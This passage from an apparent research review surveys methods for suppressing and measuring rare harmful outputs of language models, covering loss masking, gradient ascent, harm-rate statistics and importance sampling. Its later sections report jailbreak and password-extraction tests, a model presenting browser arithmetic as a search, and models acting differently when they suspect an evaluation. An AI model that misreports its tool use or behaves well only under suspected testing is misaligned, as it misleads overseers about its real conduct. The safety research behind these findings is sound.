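|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Reddit text | – | – | – | 18.78 |
| Harmless sentences only | ordinary | – | – | 17.19 |
| All sentences | ordinary | ordinary | ordinary | 17.41 |
| SLUNG, masked | ordinary | none | none | 17.14 |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | ordinary | ordinary | unlikelihood | 17.91 |

The researchers measured recognition by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. They measured toxicity with 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Ordinary training on all the Reddit text produced by far the most toxic model. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognised toxic comments better than that model and wrote much less toxic text. The model trained with no Reddit text was the least toxic but the worst at recognition. Adding only harmless Reddit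 sentences didn't improve recognition, so the benefit must have come from the toxic ones. The SLUNG models kept their advantage after instruction tuning.

The unlikelihood version's perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 4.5% higher than the masked version's, although the penalty covered less than 1% of the training tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general. They penalised only the definitely toxic group because penalising the possibly toxic group made the model slightly worse. Wrongly flagging a harmless token does less damage with masking, because the model loses the training signal from that token but doesn't learn to avoid it. None of the methods affected perplexity on OLMo's usual kind of text.

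The toxicity test used greedy decoding, so it doesn't show how SLUNG affects rare outputs. In a shorter experiment that varied the amount of toxic text, output toxicity rose slightly with that amount under masking, though much less than under ordinary training. Toxic sentences that the classifier missed may explain part of the rise under masking.

A second experiment shows that masking can suppress words that a model already uses. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU's answers about invented authors, treating the authors' names as the harmful tokens. The original model used a name in 57.5% of its answers, mostly by copying it from the question. The rate fell to 34.3% after ordinary training, 4.1% after masking and 1.5% after unlikelihood. The models trained with masking and unlikelihood learned to use pronouns or leave out the subject. They also gave fewer fully correct answers,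 20.8% with masking and 22.3% with unlikelihood, compared with 28.2% with ordinary training.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found in an experiment that suppression is easier to undo when the model can still see the unwanted text during training. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. One version masked the loss on medical tokens, and another also replaced those tokens with a placeholder. They then fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the model trained with replacement needed about four times as much medical text as the one trained with masking alone.

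### Gradient ascent during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, adds a gradient-ascent step after every 50 ordinary steps to raise the model's loss on unwanted text. They also used medical text as a stand-in for harmful text. They first removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of all tokens. The most medical of these, making up 5% of all tokens, became the negative examples for gradient ascent. They then fine-tuned the finished models on medical papers from PubMed and counted how many tokens each needed to match the PubMed loss of a model trained without filtering. The table gives the results in millions of tokens, by number of parameters.

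| Method | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1.03B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering with placeholders | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, the fine-tuning took about 20 times as many tokens with gradient ascent as with filtering alone. Loss on ordinary web text was only 0.01 higher than without filtering. Loss on correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 with filtering alone, so gradient ascent did some damage to the neighbouring subject.

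A large effect immediately after training is a poor predictor of whether suppression will last. The unlearning method in the table, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles a finished model's internal activations on medical text. At 1.03 billion parameters, it raised the loss on correct medical answers by 4.69, more than DETER's 4.09. Yet fine-tuning on 0.15 million tokens was enough to return PubMed loss to the unfiltered model's level.

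Glarou and Jaggi saw something similar when they changed the optimiser, which keeps running averages of recent gradients. DETER normally keeps separate averages for the ordinary steps and the ascent steps. When they trained the smallest model with one shared set, PubMed loss rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47 and loss on biology papers by 25.60 instead of 0.57, but recovery took no more fine-tuning than with separate averages.

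The best time to start was less clear. In a 521-million-parameter model, recovery took 16.0 times as many tokens as with filtering alone when gradient ascent started 60% of the way through pretraining, and 13.5 times as many when it ran from the beginning. The later start also damaged biology performance more. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model early in pretraining hasn't yet separated medicine from other subjects, so ascent may disrupt features they share. Larger models seem to make this separation sooner.

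The protection remains weak in absolute terms. For the largest model, 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of its pretraining data, and every method failed within the range of the attack. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once. O'Brien and colleagues reported far greater durability from filtering alone. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. However, the two studies used different tests. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on PubMed, which can also fall when a model picks up the style and vocabulary of medical papers. A model may therefore recover its loss well before it recovers its knowledge.

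DETER succeeds by making a model bad at a whole subject, including harmless questions about it, which is a different goal from lowering the rate of a rare output. A developer can't prevent insults that way, because insults consist largely of everyday words. Resistance to fine-tuning matters mainly when someone tries to restore the lost knowledge, and it doesn't measure how often an unmodified model produces harmful output.

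### Penalising toxic text

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) is closer to that problem because it uses gradient ascent against toxicity during pretraining. Coalson and colleagues first tried filtering the training data with influence functions, which estimate how much more likely toxic text would become if a training example had more weight. Removing up to 10% of the examples, starting with the most influential, reduced the toxicity of a 160-million-parameter model by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

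They then estimated the influence of individual tokens and subtracted each token's influence on harmless text, because many of the highest scores had gone to punctuation and words such as "the". They applied gradient ascent to the selected tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 2% of the training data, and the ordinary loss to the rest. The resulting models were up to 10 times less toxic than models pretrained in the ordinary way. The improvement may come partly from choosing better tokens, since the filtering test used the cruder scores for whole examples.

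Pretraining can also use a sequence-level objective. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), the model trains on continuations of 128 tokens. When a document begins unsafely, the beginning stays as context and a second model rewrites the continuation to be safe. A judge model compares the rewrite with the original text and the main model's own attempts, and DPO then trains the main model on the best and worst of them. The main model can therefore learn to recover from unsafe text, much as in the recovery training described earlier. Tan and colleagues report a relative improvement in safety of 18.5% over ordinary training when they continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and 14.4% when they trained it from scratch.

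### When toxic data helps

Li and colleagues found that toxic pretraining data can make a model easier to detoxify later. They trained OLMo-1B models from scratch on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussions, to make up between 0% and 25% of the data. The table compares average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for models trained with no 4chan data and with 10%. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations during generation to move them away from toxicity.

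| Later treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

Without further treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text. After every treatment it was the less toxic of the two, and the difference was largest with DPO and steering. The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% toxic data and then declined.

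Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so concepts share directions. If toxic text is rare in training, the direction for toxicity may overlap with those for unrelated concepts, and suppressing it then damages them too. More examples give toxicity a more distinct direction. Their measurements support this, but the effect was small. Simple classifiers trained on activations from different parts of the model were about one percentage point more accurate at detecting toxicity when 4chan posts made up 25% of the data.

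They also tested the models against automatically generated jailbreaks. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with 10% toxic data. With only 200 requests, this difference could easily be chance. Strong steering also reduced general ability more in the model trained with toxic data, whose loss on ordinary text was 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model.

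*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports another result that seems to favour harmful data. The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and began adding rewritten harmful documents at different points. Some rewrites explained the danger, and others turned the document into a request with a refusal. With ordinary sampling, a model trained only on safe text was the least safe at the end of pretraining. Models that began receiving the rewrites after 20% or 60% of the data were the safest. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, which can accidentally weaken safety training, the model that started at 20% did best.

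This is weaker evidence for training on raw toxic data than it seems, because the model trained only on safe text also missed the explanations and refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems helped more than only removing discussion of misbehaving ones. Examples of good behaviour, rather than exposure to bad behaviour, could explain both results.

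### How far the results conflict

The results mostly agree on how toxic models are after pretraining, before any later treatment. Korbak and colleagues made models less toxic by filtering the data, and Li and colleagues made them more toxic by adding 4chan posts. A developer who plans to release a model straight after pretraining therefore has no reason, based on these results, to train it on added toxic text with the ordinary loss.

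How well suppression during pretraining works after later training may depend on the kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small share of documents, but less well for tendencies that don't require special knowledge, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can put together an insult from words it learned elsewhere, but it is much less likely to work out an unpublished laboratory procedure.

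Rathi and Radford's refusal test fits this distinction. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on text with placeholders instead of medical tokens refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. They attribute this to the model only having to separate unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That wouldn't help with toxicity, because the words in a toxic sentence are usually familiar. The filtered models were also worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse one and discuss the other.

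*IF-GUIDE* is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' explanation. Coalson and colleagues report that their models have no internal direction for toxicity, which should make later detoxification harder. Yet combining their method with other alignment methods reduced toxicity further, making models 10 to 30 times less toxic than untreated ones. This may be because the models still received the toxic text as input, as SLUNG's did, and only the loss on it changed. If so, the benefit of toxic data comes from processing it as input and doesn't require learning to imitate it.

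Researchers could test this by pretraining models from scratch on the same toxic text with an ordinary, masked or reversed loss, then applying the same detoxification to each. Wang and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it changed only the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining, and the instruction tuning that followed was not designed to remove toxicity.

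## How can a fall in a very small rate be measured?

A developer who samples n responses and finds no harmful ones can conclude with 95% confidence only that the harm rate ε is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The chance of finding no harmful responses is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about exp(−nε), which drops to 5% when nε = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. Showing that a rate is below 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about three million responses with no failures, and a model whose true rate is half that limit would pass such a test only 22% of the time.

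Comparing two models takes even more responses. Suppose training halves a harm rate of 10⁻⁶. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the developer would need about 45 million responses from each model and would expect about 45 harmful responses before training and 23 after.

These figures assume that every response answers a fresh prompt drawn from real use. Three million responses could instead consist of 10,000 answers to each of 300 prompts. The concentrated model described at the beginning, which is always harmful on one prompt in a million, would almost certainly pass that test. If none of the 300 prompts produces a harmful response, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of such prompts.

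### Imperfect judges and unrealistic prompts

If an automatic judge recognises only a share s of harmful responses, a clean test limits sε instead of ε, and the upper bound rises to 3/(sn). A judge that misses half of them doubles the bound. Missed cases are harder to deal with than false alarms, because finding them requires reading the responses the judge didn't flag. The developer can estimate s from known harmful examples, but these may be easier to recognise than the ones the judge misses. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested a monitor that detects cheating by AI models, using examples that people had identified, but still treated the measured rates as lower bounds.

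The choice of test prompts can also make a rate seem to fall when it is rising in real use. Developers often test on hard prompts, ones that made earlier models fail, because these produce more failures to count. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared such tests with real ChatGPT use. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, disallowed sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the hard prompts but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies in real use. In 13 cases where a rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in only seven.

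### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability by sampling from a distribution in which the event is common. For language models, this can mean sampling from an unsafe version q of the model p. The estimate is the average of

w(y) c(y), where w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

and c(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The weight w corrects for how much more often q produces the response. RePULSe uses similar weights to choose what to train against, but here they correct a count.

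Suppose a model has two possible harmful responses, A and B, with a total probability of 10⁻⁵. The table shows two unsafe versions of the model, each of which gives a harmful response half the time.

| Response | Probability under the model | Probability under version 1 | Weight | Probability under version 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000008 | 0.4 | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.000002 | 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.499 | 0.000004 |

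A hundred samples from version 1 include about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.00002. The estimated rate of harmful responses is 50 × 0.00002 / 100 = 10⁻⁵, with a typical error of 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million responses to be as accurate.

Version 2 produces A so rarely that a set of 100 samples has about a 90% chance of containing none. The estimate is then about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is five times too low. In most other cases A appears once, and the estimate is about eight times too high. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but a developer who runs the test once will probably conclude that the model is safer than it is, and nothing in the samples would reveal the mistake.

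### From single tokens to whole responses

Wu and Hilton studied a simplified version of the problem, estimating how often random inputs would make a small model produce a particular token. The models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most probable next token. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion samples, ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have missed the token entirely.

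Because the models' outputs were deterministic, Wu and Hilton applied importance sampling to the inputs, favouring those that raised the target token's logit. One method adjusted each position separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

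Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't search for failures. Their main version splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes these are independent. It can then combine the first part from any sample with the second part from any other, turning 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. They argue that such methods could still work when searching is infeasible. For example, nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen output of the cryptographic function SHA-256, but one can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random.

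Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole responses. They made models unsafe by adding a vector that reduces refusals to their activations. In long responses, small differences between the unsafe and original models accumulate, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If each of 200 tokens is 10% more likely under the unsafe model, the weight is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. To limit this, they could have the unsafe model write only the opening tokens before the original model took over, and could mix some of the original's predictions into the unsafe model's. They used an automatic search on 10% of the requests to choose the strength of the vector, the switching point and the proportions of the mix.

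For the five models described earlier, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples across all their tests, which included tests for false statements and flattery in reply to harmless questions. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful response, so it provides little evidence about accuracy at rates below 10⁻⁴. The reference values are also rough, since ten failures in 10,000 samples give an estimated rate of 10⁻³ with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

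Estimates that needed less computation made it possible to study how wording affects risk. Another model rewrote each of 309 harmful requests 25 times. The rewrites were not designed to defeat the safety training. Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer to "How can I make someone feel inferior because of their gender?" was 5 × 10⁻¹². For a version asking for ways to "belittle" someone, it was 1.5 × 10⁻³. The first figure is far too small to check and could be a large underestimate, as with version 2 in the table. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers more often. A very low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low for other wordings of the same request.

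### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri avoid weights altogether. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, blends the logits of the original model with those of a less safe version at every token:

z = m × z_original + (1 − m) × z_unsafe

Researchers can estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request by blending it with an unsafe model. The blend is the unsafe model at m = 0 and the original model at m = 1. They measure the compliance rate at values of m between 0 and 1, then extend the trend to m = 1. If the rate is 10% at m = 0.6 and 1% at m = 0.8, a straight line through the logarithms of these rates predicts 0.1% at m = 1.

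For a single choice between two tokens, the logarithm of the odds is exactly linear in m. A small probability nearly equals the odds, so its logarithm is also almost linear in m. A response involves many such choices, and the pattern is not guaranteed to hold for the whole response. Pernice and Aranguri found that it held approximately for rates well below 100%, and they fit the line only to rates below 50%.

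The test of Logit Path Extrapolation used Qwen3-4B, with the copy without the refusal direction as the unsafe model. It kept only those of HarmBench's 200 standard requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. These were split into two groups by whether they produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 samples. The method separated the groups as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer samples. The measure of success was the probability that a request from the riskier group received a higher estimate than one from the safer group. This measures how well the method ranks requests, so it would not change if every estimate were ten times too high.

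Logit Path Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but the comparison used a simpler form of importance sampling than Angell and colleagues did. It drew all its samples directly from the unsafe model, without searching for a version closer to the original.

The method needs a second model in which the same failure is common, and it depends on the straight line continuing beyond the measured points. With at most 100 samples per blend, the smallest nonzero rate it can measure is 1%. Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁵ therefore requires extending the line across at least three powers of ten, and a slight bend could cause a large error.

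### Testing without the model's weights

Outside testers often can't see a model's weights or logits. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures using only the model's responses. Its method, RareTrap, turns random numbers into prompts using a fixed formula. It keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses, tries small variations on them and repeats this with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of the new ones pass the second, and a fifth of the next group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002.

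Eshra and colleagues measured how often ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced excessively long responses, using as few as 200 tests per estimate. They also measured repetition in the open models. Both failures come in degrees, so the search can approach them gradually. It would have more trouble with a sudden insult if the responses just before it gave no sign that one was close. The results also depend on the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the measured rates as rates in real use.

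### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest probability of harm from any one prompt will rise as a model answers more prompts. Let h be a prompt's probability of eliciting harm, and let Q(n) be the value of h that only one prompt in n exceeds. They found that −ln Q(n) often falls as a power of n. Suppose that one prompt in 100 exceeds h = 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴. Multiplying n by ten halves the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. Testing 1,000 prompts could therefore help predict a prompt that elicits harm one time in ten, even if none of the test responses were harmful.

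The method converts each h to a score, −ln(−ln h), plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, then fits a straight line and extends it. In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, when 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

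Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and checked them for a key term. Its forecasts of whether any prompt's h would exceed 0.5 were correct in 75% of cases. Importance sampling could reduce the compute needed for these forecasts by estimating h for whole responses.

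The forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and even then a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts labelled toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can solve this if a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones.

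### Can the estimate become a training objective?

A developer who can estimate a harm rate could train the model to lower the estimate. Wu and Hilton note that this works directly when the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters. Minimising an estimate from importance sampling over inputs is essentially adversarial training. Activation extrapolation, however, can give a positive estimate without finding any failures. Minimising that estimate would be a new way to suppress a harmful output that nobody has seen, so minimising estimates generalises adversarial training. Wu and Hilton did not test this idea, and their extrapolation method was less accurate than importance sampling.

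With importance sampling over responses, the gradient of the estimate is the average of w(y) c(y) ∇ log p(y), which is the policy gradient for expected harm computed from the unsafe model's samples. Because the estimate has errors, training can lower it much more than it lowers the true harm rate. In the earlier table, a developer using version 2 would usually see only response B. Eliminating B would bring the estimate close to zero, but the true harm rate would fall by only 20%. Checking the result requires a different measurement, ideally one that doesn't use the same unsafe model.

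Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test group and a large group that stands in for real use. Jones and colleagues' method forecasts the highest risk scores in the large group from the small one, and the loss is

Σⱼ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²

where j runs over the highest scores and wⱼ sets how much each one counts. A model could lower this loss by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses a gradient only when following it would lower that prompt's risk.

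In the main language experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B a secret password and tried to extract it. The strongest attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test group of 44 usually contained none, while a group of 891 usually contained at least one. On new passwords, training to make failures predictable reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for training directly against the risk scores. Both methods lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the first method's better forecasts didn't make the model less safe.

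The advantage was smaller in other settings. For an agent crossing a grid with rare traps, the new loss reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary reward training by a factor of 15. On the toxic user prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

The password scores measured only the first token of the reply, so a model could have improved them by leaking the password later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 full replies from a version with 4 billion parameters. The password appeared in 388 replies before training and in none afterwards. By the rule of three, this limits the remaining leak rate to about 0.04%. The far smaller probabilities from the password scores apply only to the first token.

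### Failure rates in real use

Developers sometimes publish only the relative change in a failure rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. An 80% reduction could be a fall from one in 100 to one in 500, or from one in a million to one in five million.

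Williams and colleagues at OpenAI give absolute rates. Before a release, they take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the last reply and have the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader counts the failures, and the researchers repeat the count on real conversations after the release. The table shows some of the results per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
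|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The simulation's forecast for the rate of calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with a web browsing tool but presents this as a search, was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a much smaller median error, a factor of 1.5, across several releases. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but it did better on the failures whose rates changed most.

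Even rates measured in real use are uncertain when failures are rare. If each of the two self-harm rates came from 700,000 replies, they would correspond to about 36 and 26 failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was also limited to users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and it excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

OpenAI says that the simulation can't be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of failure takes more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for ten new kinds. For a 95% chance of detecting all ten, each would have to appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, or about 29 times per million.

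### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify conversations by whether they came from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests. Models mention the possibility much less often without a prompt to consider it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that it might be in an alignment test in 26.8% of tests for scheming and 0.018% of real conversations.

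GPT-5.2 reasoned more often about oversight in general, in 61.9% of the scheming tests and 0.12% of real conversations. These figures don't show that this reasoning made it behave better, but even a small difference in behaviour could badly distort the measurement of a rare failure.

Suppose a model responds harmfully once in ten million times when it suspects it is being tested and once in 100,000 times when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 95% of test cases, the test will measure a harm rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁷. If it is almost never suspicious in real use, the rate there will be about 10⁻⁵, or 17 times as high. Running more of the same tests would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Replaying real conversations should reduce it, and counting failures after release avoids it unless the model mistakes real use for a test.
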